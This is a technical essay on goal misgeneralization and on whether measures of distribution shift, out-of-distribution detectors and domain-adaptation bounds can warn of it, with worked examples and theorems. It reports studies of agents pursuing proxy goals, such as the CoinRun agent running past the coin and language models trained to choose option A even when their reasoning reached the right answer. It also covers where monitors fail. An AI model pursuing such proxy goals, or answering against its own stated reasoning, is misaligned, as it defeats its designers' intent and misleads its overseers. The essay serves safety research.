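# Measuring how far deployment is from training to anticipate goal misgeneralization

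## What goal misgeneralization is and what a warning would have to detect

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a machine-learning system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that its designers did not intend. It can happen even if the designers' feedback was right on every training example, because more than one goal can fit that feedback perfectly. The failure appears only when the system receives an input on which those goals require different actions.

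That suggests measuring how far the conditions of use have drifted from the conditions of training, and treating a large distance as a warning. The training distribution, usually written S (for "source"), gives the probability of each input in training. The deployment distribution, T (for "target"), gives the probability of each input in use. Any difference between S and T is a distribution shift. Researchers have many ways to measure distribution shift, but they built most of them to anticipate falling accuracy. It is much less clear that these measures track changes in the goal a system pursues, rather than just changes in its inputs.

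### Keeping the skill, losing the goal

The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). The researchers used reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take, to train agents on CoinRun, a simple platform video game. The player starts at the left end of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to the end wall. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the wall.

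"Run to the wall" and "run right" fit the agent's behavior equally well, so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to establish which goal it had learned. The agent ran straight through the wall all 114 times it got there. The coin may have had some influence, since the agent missed it less often than an agent blind to coins would have. But when Shah, Varma and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization*, 2022) repeated the experiment, their agent earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or invisible.

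Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, an agent's goal misgeneralizes when the agent gets low reward in a changed environment but still acts capably and appears to optimize some other reward. To make "appears to" precise, they compare the probability that the agent's path came from something pursuing a reward with the probability that it came from a fixed rule linking observations to actions. In a small grid world, the reward-seeking explanation had a probability of 0.9999 for a path that led to the goal's old location and about 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered at random. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

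Shah and colleagues extend the definition beyond RL and require that the system still be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would be enough for it to achieve that goal. They do not require the system to have any inner representation of a goal. In one of their examples, they showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked dialogues in which it asked the user for the values of two unknown variables and then did the arithmetic. When given an expression with no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering.

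An agent that loses its skills behaves differently from one that competently pursues the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed the partner skillfully and scored far worse than if it had moved at random. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that giving a planning agent a more accurate model of the world should reduce its incompetent failures, yet could make goal misgeneralization worse, since the agent would plan more competently toward the wrong goal. A monitor that looks only for incompetent behavior may therefore miss goal misgeneralization.

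It is less certain how often this happens outside the laboratory. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, judged the known examples sparse, open to interpretation and not in themselves harmful. Many came from researchers who set out to produce the failure, as Shah and colleagues say of their own examples.

### Proxy goals and distinguishing inputs

"Run right" is a proxy goal for the CoinRun agent, an unintended goal that earns the same reward as the intended one on the training inputs. A level with the coin in the middle is a distinguishing input, one on which the two goals require different actions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formalizes these ideas in a theorem that allows for a few distinguishing levels in training.

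Suppose a share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels are distinguishing. Suppose also that total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1, and that an agent optimally pursuing the proxy can lose more than C on each distinguishing level and loses nothing elsewhere. An agent that always pursues the proxy then loses at most α on average in training. If training can stop anywhere within ε of the best possible reward, and α is no larger than ε, that agent is an acceptable result of training. In deployment, it can lose more than βC on average. With α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, the average loss is at most 0.01 in training but can exceed 0.45 in deployment. The theorem shows that such an agent can pass training, but not how likely training is to produce one.

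The overall distance between S and T does not appear in this argument. What counts is how much probability sits on distinguishing inputs. New background art in every CoinRun level would make every deployment image unlike every training image and leave β where it was. Langosco and colleagues also found that goal misgeneralization fell sharply once just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. If distance means the amount of probability one would have to move to turn S into T, that change shortens it by only 2%. (A measure that asks whether S covers the test levels at all would register a much bigger change, so the choice among formal divergences matters.)

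A distance computed from the inputs alone can't show which models have learned a proxy goal. In a language-model version of CoinRun, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, trained models on multiple-choice math problems whose correct answer was always option A, then tested them with the options shuffled. Llama 3.1 8B chose A 94% of the time and got 31% of the questions right. When trained on shuffled options instead, the same model chose A 26% of the time and got 82% right. Some models worked out the right number in their written reasoning but still picked A. Qwen2.5 3B did this on about 19% of items by a numeric check and 66% according to a language model acting as judge. Yet larger Qwen2.5 models, given the same biased training, mostly kept answering correctly. The questions were the same for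 all of them, so any distance computed from the questions alone is the same too, and at best could indicate that a proxy goal would now matter.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

Researchers sort shifts by what changes. In covariate shift, the inputs change in frequency or kind, while the right response to each input stays the same. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) gives the example of a traffic-light controller that takes the number of vehicles in each lane as input. When traffic grows, the controller receives counts that were rare in training. In concept shift, the right response to the same input changes. In an example from *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a word that used to signal a bad review becomes slang for something good, and a program that sorts reviews by sentiment misclassifies sentences it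 used to get right.

From the designer's point of view, moving the coin is covariate shift, because the right response is still to go to the coin. The designer knows this, but the training data do not determine it. In *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, Chen and Xia (2026) prove that when deployment inputs fall outside the region that training covers, the training distribution does not determine a right response to them, so concept shift as usually defined has no definite value there. They propose a replacement definition that compares nearby training and deployment inputs. Inputs that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy can easily lie outside the region that training covers, as they did in the original CoinRun training.

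### Two questions about unfamiliar data

A monitor can check whether a batch of recent inputs comes from the same distribution as the training data, or whether a single input is unfamiliar. People often confuse these two checks. A two-sample test does the first by statistically comparing two batches of data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector does the second by scoring each input on how unlike the training data it appears.

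Knowing whether a batch of inputs has shifted does not tell us whether any one input is out of distribution, or vice versa. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) studies two-sample tests on images and states that its method cannot decide whether a given image is out of distribution. One of its simulated shifts removes some of the images of one class, which changes the class proportions but leaves every remaining image ordinary. Conversely, if one CoinRun level in a thousand had a moved coin, a batch statistic would barely change, but the agent would still run past that coin.

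Two numbers dominate reports on OOD detectors. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the detector scores a random shifted input above a random familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. FPR@95 is the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the shifted ones. Take a made-up detector that scores 100 familiar inputs and 20 shifted ones:

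| Score | Familiar inputs | Shifted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 15 |
| 6 | 30 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 70 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

Pairing each of the 20 shifted inputs with each of the 100 familiar ones gives 2,000 pairs. The fifteen shifted inputs that score 8 are higher than every familiar input, which accounts for 1,500 pairs. The four that score 5 are higher than the seventy familiar inputs that score 2, which adds 280, and the one that scores 1 adds none. AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the shifted input scores higher, so it is 1,780/2,000, or 0.89. Catching 95% of the shifted inputs, or 19 of the 20, requires a threshold of 5, which also flags the thirty familiar inputs that score 6. FPR@95, the share of familiar inputs flagged at that threshold, is therefore 30%.

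Even with an AUROC of 0.89, this detector raises about 3,000 false alarms to find nine or ten real cases if only 10 of 10,000 inputs in use are shifted. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) reports the same problem in surveillance video at ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour. At the threshold that caught 90% of the anomalous frames, the median was about 32,000 false alarms an hour.

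Papers also differ on which inputs count as positives when computing FPR@95. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) treats shifted inputs as the positives, as in the example above. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats familiar inputs as the positives, so its FPR@95 is the share of shifted inputs the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones. For the detector in the table, this is 25%.

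The larger problem for goal misgeneralization is that both measures count flagging any shifted input as a success, whether or not the input is distinguishing. A detector with a perfect AUROC could flag new background art and moved coins alike, and its score would not show which alarms to act on.

### Unfamiliar compared with what?

Every detector needs a reference sample of familiar inputs. For the CoinRun agent, the training levels can serve as that sample, and researchers have since tried detectors on that game. A language model has no single training set. Developers first train it to predict text from a very large corpus (pretraining), then adjust it on a smaller set of chosen examples (fine-tuning), and often train it further with RL on answers the model itself produces.

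Researchers have used quite different references for what counts as familiar. *LMD3* (2024) counts a query as familiar only if it comes directly from the training corpus. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) treats the fine-tuning data as familiar and uses the pretrained model to represent all other text. *Trust The Typical* (2026) learns what is typical from curated examples of safe use, which need not resemble the training data.

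Whether a detector flags an input can depend on which training data it uses as its reference. A math question with its correct answer at option C is presumably not new relative to pretraining, since large text corpora contain many quizzes. But it is completely new relative to the RL stage in the experiment by Mishra and colleagues, which is where the models learned to choose A. A detector that used the pretraining corpus as its reference would be unlikely to flag the question.

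*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) raises the related worry that test data may overlap with pretraining data, so a drop in performance may reflect the distance from all the training data combined. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by using a model trained from scratch on synthetic stories that should contain no typos, so that typos would be new to it. Nobody can ensure this for a model already trained on much of the internet.

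T is no easier to specify. People adapt their prompts to what a model gives them, so, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, the data a deployed model receives depend partly on its own behavior. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how, in agents that call software tools, one odd tool result enters the history on which every later decision depends, and errors compound. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues trained an agent on 25-step games in which monsters were nearly always present and then let it play for 200 steps. The agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept prioritizing shields it no longer needed over the apples that earned its reward. The shift came solely from the longer run, so a check at the start of the game would not have detected it.

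### What a useful warning has to do

The first requirement for a warning is that it come in time. Shah and colleagues recommend monitoring deployed models for goal misgeneralization, ideally to catch it before it becomes catastrophic. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) compared batch tests on windows of 16 to 64 aerial photographs with detectors that score one photograph at a time. The batch tests generally detected the shift better, especially with larger windows, but they add a delay because each window has to fill first. The single-image detectors gave their scores within milliseconds but were much weaker, with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.77 and false-positive rates of 83% to 88% at the 95% setting. If an agent can do serious damage with one action, a test that needs 64 examples may well detect the problem only after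 the damage is done.

A warning also has to ignore harmless novelty. Rabanser and colleagues observe that distributions shift constantly in practice, often harmlessly. They suggest having someone label the most unusual inputs and checking the model's accuracy on those. That seems sensible for a classifier, but it requires a person who knows the right answers, and it measures accuracy rather than goals. The alternative is to raise the threshold until the number of alarms is manageable, but subtle changes tend to be the first the detector then misses.

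Some of those subtle changes are the ones a warning would have to detect. In the shuffled math test, one has to solve a question to see that it differs from the training questions. Shah and colleagues imagine a harder case, in which a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic has learned to book restaurants instead of whatever kind of meeting its user prefers. When the pandemic comes, the user asks to catch up with a friend in the same words as before, but the right response has changed. A detector that reads only the request cannot detect that change.

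## Divergence measures and the error bounds built on them

A divergence measures how different two distributions are. Learning theorists use divergences to bound how much worse a model can do in deployment than in training, and these bounds are the main formal reason to hope that distance from training could work as a warning. The bounds concern wrong answers rather than wrong goals, but if we treat each goal as a rule that picks an action for every input, they also limit how often a proxy goal leads to the wrong action.

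A simplified version of CoinRun keeps the arithmetic easy. The player starts in the middle of a level, the end wall is always on the right, and the only decision is whether to go left or right. The rule "go to the wall" always outputs right. The designers intend the rule "go to the coin", which outputs whichever side the coin is on. In training the coin is always on the right, so both rules give the same output.

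### Six ways to measure a shift

Total variation is the strictest of the common measures:

d₁(S, T) = 2 × max |P_S(B) − P_T(B)|, where B ranges over all sets of inputs.

P_S(B) is the probability that an input from S falls in B. One finds the set of inputs whose probability changes most between training and deployment, and doubles the change. The result runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 2, for distributions that never produce the same input. (Strictly the formula needs a supremum, since there may be no single largest value. Some papers also drop the factor of 2, which matters when comparing their figures.)

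Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give two reasons to look for something else. Nobody can estimate total variation accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. It also counts every possible set of inputs, including sets that make no difference to any rule the learner might choose. They therefore use the H-divergence, where H, the hypothesis class, is the set of rules available to the learner and each rule h outputs 0 or 1:

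d_H(S, T) = 2 × max |P_S(h(x) = 1) − P_T(h(x) = 1)|, where h ranges over H.

The divergence measures how much the rate of outputting 1 changes between the two distributions, for the rule in H where it changes most. It depends heavily on which rules H contains. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) points out that if H contains only the two constant rules, the divergence is 0 for any pair of distributions, and if H contains every possible rule, it becomes total variation.

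The HΔH-divergence (read "H delta H") compares pairs of rules:

d_HΔH(S, T) = 2 × max |P_S(h(x) ≠ h′(x)) − P_T(h(x) ≠ h′(x))|, where h and h′ range over H.

The HΔH-divergence is based on the pair of rules in a class H whose rate of disagreement changes most between training and deployment. Of the six measures, it is the closest to the worry about proxy goals, because it is large when two rules agree throughout training and differ in deployment. Ben-David and colleagues contrast it with the Rényi divergence, which is infinite when training and deployment have no inputs in common. Even then, the HΔH-divergence is large only if rules in H disagree on the new inputs.

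Mansour and colleagues extended the idea beyond right-or-wrong answers in *Domain Adaptation* (2009). Their discrepancy distance is

disc(S, T) = max |E_S[ℓ(h(x), h′(x))] − E_T[ℓ(h(x), h′(x))]|, where h and h′ again range over H.

E_S is the average over S, and ℓ is any loss that measures how far apart two outputs are, so the discrepancy also works for rules that output numbers. If ℓ is 1 for different outputs and 0 for equal ones, the discrepancy is half the HΔH-divergence.

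Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and Wasserstein distance make no reference to the learner's rules. MMD needs a kernel k, a function that scores how similar two inputs are:

MMD²(S, T) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ come from S, and y and y′ come from T. It is large when inputs resemble others from their own distribution more than they resemble inputs from the other one. The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance over which one would have to carry probability to turn S into T:

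W₁(S, T) = min E[distance(x, y)], over all ways of pairing inputs x from S with inputs y from T.

These measures can rank the same two shifts in opposite orders. Suppose the coin is always one tile to the right of the player's starting point in training, one tile to the left of it in one deployment, and 51 tiles to the right of it in another. The input is the coin's position, H contains only the coin rule and the wall rule, and the kernel is a bell curve with a width of 10 tiles.

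| Measure | Coin one tile to the left | Coin 51 tiles to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 2 | 2 |
| H-divergence | 2 | 0 |
| HΔH-divergence | 2 | 0 |
| Discrepancy | 1 | 0 |
| MMD | 0.20 | 1.41 |
| Wasserstein distance | 2 tiles | 50 tiles |

Only the shift to the left makes the two goals require different actions. MMD and Wasserstein distance rank the other shift as larger, which is the wrong order for anticipating goal misgeneralization, and total variation doesn't distinguish the two. The measures that depend on the rules in H rank the shifts correctly, but only because H contains just the two relevant rules.

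### Estimating the divergence with a classifier

To estimate the H-divergence, one can train a classifier to tell the two datasets apart. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues proposed this in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006), and Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, describe the usual recipe. Label a batch of training inputs 0 and an equal batch of deployment inputs 1. Train a classifier on part of the combined data, measure its error rate e on the rest, and compute

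proxy A-distance = 2(1 − 2e).

The A stands for the collection of input sets that the classifiers can pick out. The formula follows from the definition of the H-divergence. A classifier h is wrong when it outputs 1 on a training input or 0 on a deployment input, so its error on an equal mixture is e = ½[P_S(h = 1) + P_T(h = 0)]. Since P_T(h = 0) = 1 − P_T(h = 1), this rearranges to P_T(h = 1) − P_S(h = 1) = 1 − 2e. Doubling that gap gives the formula, 2(1 − 2e). Its value is 0 for a classifier that does no better than a coin flip, 1 for one that errs a quarter of the time, and 2 for one that never errs.

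A classifier with high error can still identify every level on which the two goals differ. If the coin moves to the left in 10% of deployment levels and nothing else changes, the goals differ only on those levels, and the best possible classifier labels a level "deployment" when the coin is on the left. It is wrong on the other 90% of deployment levels and on no training levels, so its error is 45% and the proxy A-distance is only 0.2.

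The result also depends on how the inputs are represented. In 2006, Ben-David and colleagues compared 500,000 words of text from *The Wall Street Journal* with 500,000 words of abstracts from the medical database MEDLINE. With about 3 million yes-or-no features describing the words and their contexts, the proxy A-distance was 1.796, which corresponds to a classifier that mistakes the source of a text about 5% of the time. Compressing the features at random into 200 dimensions lowered the distance to 0.223, and compressing them with a method that matches words playing similar roles in the two kinds of text lowered it to 0.211.

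The researchers then trained a program on the newspaper text to label parts of speech and ran it on the medical text. It mislabeled 25% of the words with the full features, 56% with the random compression and 22% with the matched one. The two compressions gave almost the same distance between the texts but very different error rates. The random compression had discarded information the program needed for the task, and its loss was high on the newspaper text too.

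A high proxy A-distance is good evidence of a shift, but a low one is weak evidence that there isn't one, because the classifier may have been poor. Redko, Morvant and colleagues illustrate this in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (2020) with two intermingled samples that a straight-line classifier can't separate and a curved one separates fairly well. Finding the best linear classifier is also computationally intractable in general, so, as Ben-David and colleagues note, the trained classifier yields a lower bound on the sample H-divergence, which is in turn a lower bound on the sample HΔH-divergence. A guarantee about deployment error needs an upper bound.

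The amount of data needed depends on which of these one wants to show. For m inputs from each distribution, Ben-David and colleagues give the guarantee

d_H(S, T) ≤ (divergence between the samples) + 4√[(v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m],

which holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Here v is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of H, the largest number of points that the rules in H can label in every possible way. Straight lines can do this for three points in a plane but never for four, so their VC dimension is 3.

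For straight lines in a plane, keeping the square-root term to at most 0.1 with 95% confidence requires about 62,000 inputs from each distribution. Linear rules on 1,600 word features, the kind Ben-David and colleagues used for product reviews, have a VC dimension of 1,601 and require about 47 million. A class with a VC dimension of a billion would need about 50 trillion. For the HΔH-divergence, the VC dimension can double, which roughly doubles these numbers.

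These worst-case figures cover every rule in H at once. Measuring the error of one trained classifier takes far fewer samples. With 1,000 held-out inputs from each distribution, the margin of error on the proxy A-distance is at most about 0.09, which is plenty to show that a shift exists. The worst-case figures apply when the goal is to show that no rule in H could detect a shift.

### The bound, step by step

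The best-known result connecting divergence to error is the bound that Ben-David and colleagues prove for rules with two possible outputs. Write err_S(h) and err_T(h) for the probability that rule h gives the wrong answer in training and in deployment. Write dis_S(h, h′) and dis_T(h, h′) for the probability that two rules disagree. Let b be the rule in H with the lowest sum of training and deployment error, and call that sum the joint error, λ = err_S(b) + err_T(b). Then for every rule h in H,

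err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ.

The proof takes five steps.

1. If h is wrong on a deployment input, then either b is wrong on it too or h and b disagree on it. So err_T(h) ≤ err_T(b) + dis_T(h, b).
2. The disagreement in deployment is at most the disagreement in training plus the change between the two. So dis_T(h, b) ≤ dis_S(h, b) + |dis_T(h, b) − dis_S(h, b)|.
3. The HΔH-divergence is twice the largest such change for any pair of rules in H, and h and b are one such pair. So the change is at most ½ d_HΔH(S, T).
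4. If h and b disagree on a training input, at least one of them is wrong. So dis_S(h, b) ≤ err_S(h) + err_S(b).
5. Putting these together gives err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + err_S(b) + err_T(b), and the last two terms are λ.

Most of the bound's looseness comes from step 3, which replaces the change in disagreement between two particular rules with the largest change for any pair in H, however implausible that pair. If H is large, the bound can be far above the true error.

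Other versions trim some of the slack. The bound that Mansour and colleagues proved with the discrepancy distance compares h with the best training rule and the best deployment rule separately. According to Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2017), in *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation*, the error term in the Ben-David bound can be up to three times higher in some cases. Germain and colleagues themselves replace the worst pair with an average over a weighted set of rules, which gives a divergence that never exceeds half the HΔH-divergence. (Later researchers have built tighter bounds on the disagreement between rules that fit the training data.)

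### What one can measure without deployment labels

Measuring training error requires only labeled training data, and measuring the divergence requires inputs from both distributions but no labels. Not needing deployment labels is a major advantage, because a monitor can collect deployment inputs even when the correct responses are unknown.

Joint error is different, because err_T(b) depends on the right answers in deployment. Germain and colleagues state that one can estimate it only with labels from both distributions. Ben-David and colleagues observe that anyone with enough labeled deployment data to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a model from elsewhere in the first place. In their own experiments on product reviews they treated λ as negligible and left it out. Even then, for some pairs of product types the divergence alone was above ½, so they warned against reading the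 bound as a numerical estimate of error. (How well such distances track real losses is a separate empirical question.)

Leaving λ out is defensible if one expects the same simple rule to work in both training and deployment. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledged in 2006 that one can construct a problem where some rule in H fits the training data but none fits both training and deployment. They believed that such problems do not arise in realistic applications when H is rich enough. That assumption seems reasonable for labeling parts of speech, since a noun in a newspaper is also a noun in a medical abstract, but much less safe for a system that serves users whose wishes change.

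Changing the divergence does not generally remove the term that nobody can estimate from the available data. Most of the bounds that Redko and colleagues tabulate contain such a term, including most of those based on MMD or Wasserstein distance. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) derives a Wasserstein bound without λ. Deployment error is at most the sum of the training error, a term for changes in how common each class is, and L times the average Wasserstein distance between training and deployment inputs of the same class, where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of distance. But computing this bound requires sorting the deployment inputs into classes, and if the classes are the right actions, that again requires the missing labels.

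### Three worked cases

The table applies the bound to an agent that has learned to go to the wall. In case (a), the coin is on the left in 30% of deployment levels. In case (b), the coin is where it was in training, but every level has new scenery. In case (c), the levels look the same as in training, but in 30% of them the designers now want the player to head left, away from the coin.

| Case | Training error | ½ HΔH-divergence | λ | Bound | True error |
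|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Coin moves | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| (b) Scenery changes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (c) Wanted action changes | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

**(a) The coin moves.** Let H contain only the coin rule and the wall rule. They never disagree in training but disagree on 30% of deployment levels, so the HΔH-divergence is 0.6. The coin rule is right everywhere, so λ is zero. The bound is therefore 0.3, which equals the agent's true error. More generally, if the coin moves in a fraction q of levels, the divergence is 2q and both the bound and the error are q. A larger H would not change this, because the HΔH-divergence cannot exceed total variation, which is also 2q.

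Distance from training gives about as good a warning here as it could, but, as in the shuffled math test, it does not depend on which goal the agent learned. An agent that learned to go to the coin also made no errors in training, so its bound is also 0.3, even though its true error is zero.

This result also depends heavily on H being small. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, give a sample-size formula for finite classes, by which about 880 levels are enough to estimate the error of both rules to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. But anyone who can write down the proxy goal can check directly whether it calls for a different action than the intended goal does. A monitor is most useful when nobody has thought of the proxy, and then H has to be large enough to include it.

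**(b) The scenery changes.** Let H be a rich class, such as all the rules a neural network could implement. It includes rules that depend on the background, for example "head right in the old scenery and left in the new". This rule agrees with "go to the coin" on every training level and disagrees with it on every deployment level. The HΔH-divergence is therefore 2, its maximum. The bound is 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, which is vacuous because no error rate can exceed 1. The agent makes no errors, however, because it heads right in every level, which is the correct action.

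With only the coin and wall rules in H, the divergence in this case would be 0. The large value still reflects a real possibility, since the training data don't rule out that the agent learned the odd rule, and the bound covers that possibility along with every other. But the divergence is useless as a warning because, once the scenery is new, nothing else changes it. If every deployment level has new scenery and the coin also moves in a fraction q of them, the divergence is 2 whether q is 0, 0.3 or 1.

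**(c) The wanted action changes.** The levels look the same as before, so S and T are the same distribution of inputs, and every divergence in this section is 0, however rich H is and however much data one collects. Any rule gives the same output for a level in training and in deployment, so it must be wrong in one of them wherever the right action has changed. The lowest possible sum of errors, λ, is 0.3 and accounts for all of the agent's error, which a monitor without labels cannot detect. The scheduling assistant that Shah and colleagues imagined is an example, if the detector reads only the user's request.

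An agent that had learned the intended goal would fail just as often here, because the failure comes from concept shift rather than from confusing the coin with the wall. The case still matters for monitoring, because deployment error can be large even when the measured distance is zero.

A learned representation can produce the same blind spot even when the original inputs plainly differ. Zhao and colleagues construct an example in which training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and deployment inputs between 1 and 2. The right answer is 1 for any input between −½ and 3/2, and 0 otherwise, so a single rule is correct everywhere and λ is 0. A representation that shifts the training inputs up by 1 and the deployment inputs down by 1 spreads both evenly between 0 and 1, so every measure of distance between them is 0. But the right answers in the two datasets are then opposite, so for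 any rule applied to the shifted inputs, the training and deployment errors add up to 1.

Ganin and colleagues train networks to produce features from which a classifier can't tell training data from deployment data. This improved accuracy on several benchmarks, but making the inputs look similar "cannot create labels where there is no source information" (*From Approximation to Emergence*). If a monitor measures distance on a model's internal features, it may report a low value because the model has discarded the differences that matter.

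### From wrong answers to lost reward

The Ben-David bound limits how often a model gives wrong answers, assuming its outputs don't affect which inputs it receives. Designers usually judge an agent by its return, the total reward it collects over an episode, and an agent's actions affect which inputs it receives next. Both differences weaken the link between divergence and harm.

Some wrong actions lose more reward than others. Suppose each level takes 100 steps and the coin and wall goals require different actions at only one step, the jump that reaches the coin. If the coin has moved in half of all levels, an agent that runs to the wall takes the wrong action on just 0.5% of steps but loses half of the available reward. A bound on the share of wrong actions could therefore be small even when the loss is large. Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoid this problem by using regret, the gap between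 an agent's expected return and the best achievable one. In case (a), if the agent can lose more than C on each distinguishing level, their theorem gives a possible average loss of more than qC rather than an error rate of q.

A deeper problem arises when actions influence later inputs. The proof compares h and b on the same distribution T, but in this case each policy (a rule for choosing actions) produces its own T. If the best joint rule had been acting, it would have received different inputs, so step 1 no longer makes sense as written.

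In imitation learning, an agent learns by copying an expert, and its mistakes can change the inputs it sees later. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider an imitator that errs with probability e in the situations the expert visits. Its extra loss over N steps can grow as N²e rather than Ne. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal derivation. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is e(1 − e)^(t−1), and if the imitator never recovers, it gets that step and all later ones wrong, which is N − t + 1 steps. With N = 100 and e = 0.01, the expected number of wrong steps is about 37. It would be 1 if mistakes had no effect on later inputs.

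How fast the extra cost grows depends on whether the agent can recover from a mistake. Suppose the agent's error rate is e in the situations its own actions lead to, and a single wrong action adds at most u to the total cost if the expert then takes over. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is then at most uNe. Their algorithm, DAgger, aims for this bound by letting the agent act, asking the expert what it should have done in the situations it reached, and adding those answers to the training data. If a wrong action is irreversible, u can be as large as N, which makes the bound quadratic in N again.

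Newer work has shown that errors need not compound even without such queries. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyzes imitators that use the same policy at every step and train with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes giving the expert's action a low probability. If the expert is deterministic and the class of policies contains it, the loss of return grows only linearly with the length of the episode, and not at all when the range of the total reward is fixed. In the paper's tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer episodes did not make the imitator worse. Errors can compound much more severely when actions are continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs a problem in which a small deviation grows by at least a sixteenth at each step until it reaches a ceiling.

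These results apply to an imitator that acts in the same environment as its expert, so they don't cover changes to the environment such as moving the coin. They also describe a different failure from goal misgeneralization. The imitator fails by drifting into situations unlike any in its training data, which a detector could notice. An agent that competently pursues a proxy goal may run past the coin and still spend the rest of the level in fairly familiar surroundings.

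Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat each whole level as a single input, which makes T fixed again because the agent's actions do not influence which level it gets. This works well for games, but it is harder to see what would count as a level for an assistant whose users adapt to it over months. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) adds that existing theory largely assumes static distributions, while real deployment can switch between regimes that nobody observes directly.

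With levels as the inputs, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a guarantee on return that does not depend on the distance between training and deployment. Suppose that training minimizes the agent's regret on the worst possible distribution of levels, instead of maximizing average reward over S, and gets within ε of the minimum. Then, for any deployment distribution over those levels, the agent's expected return is within ε of the best achievable. The guarantee requires that designers can generate distinguishing levels during training and that the reward in those levels favors the intended goal.

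## What unlabeled deployment data cannot establish

The best-known bound on deployment error contains a term, λ, that nobody can estimate without deployment labels. Impossibility theorems rule out any method that avoids this limitation using only labeled training data and unlabeled deployment inputs. Most of these theorems rest on the observation that two situations can produce exactly the same data and still require opposite actions.

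### Why covariate shift adds so little

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, consider a learner that receives labeled training examples and unlabeled deployment inputs and outputs a rule. They call a condition sufficient if a single learner can, with high probability, come close to the best rule in H for every pair of training and deployment distributions that meets the condition. The sample sizes may depend only on the desired accuracy and confidence. A small HΔH-divergence and a small λ are sufficient together, but covariate shift, the assumption that each input has the same right answer in training and deployment, cannot replace either one.

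A version of their main example shows that covariate shift can't replace a small λ, even when the HΔH-divergence is small. The inputs are 2,000 evenly spaced points on a line, and H contains the threshold rules, which output 1 below some point and 0 above it. The points alternate between deployment and training, starting with deployment. The right answer is 1 at every deployment point and 0 at every training point. Training and deployment share no inputs, so covariate shift holds. Any stretch of the line contains nearly equal numbers of both kinds of point, so the HΔH-divergence is only 0.002. Yet a threshold rule that makes no training errors gets at most one of the 1,000 deployment points right, and λ is 0.999.

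A smarter learner would do no better in general. Redko and colleagues state the theorem for any hypothesis class H with finite VC dimension on an infinite set of inputs. However small the divergence has to be, there are training and deployment distributions within that limit on which every learner can fail. For any learner and sample size, some assignment of correct labels gives a deployment error of at least ½ with probability at least ½.

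The proof uses separate training and deployment inputs, as in the example, and compares two worlds that are identical except that the right answer for every deployment input is reversed. The learner receives the same data in both worlds, so it outputs the same rule. If this rule gets a deployment input right in one world, it gets that input wrong in the other, so the two deployment error rates add up to 1 and at least one of them is ½ or more. This is true for every possible sample, so the learner must fail at least half the time in one of the two worlds.

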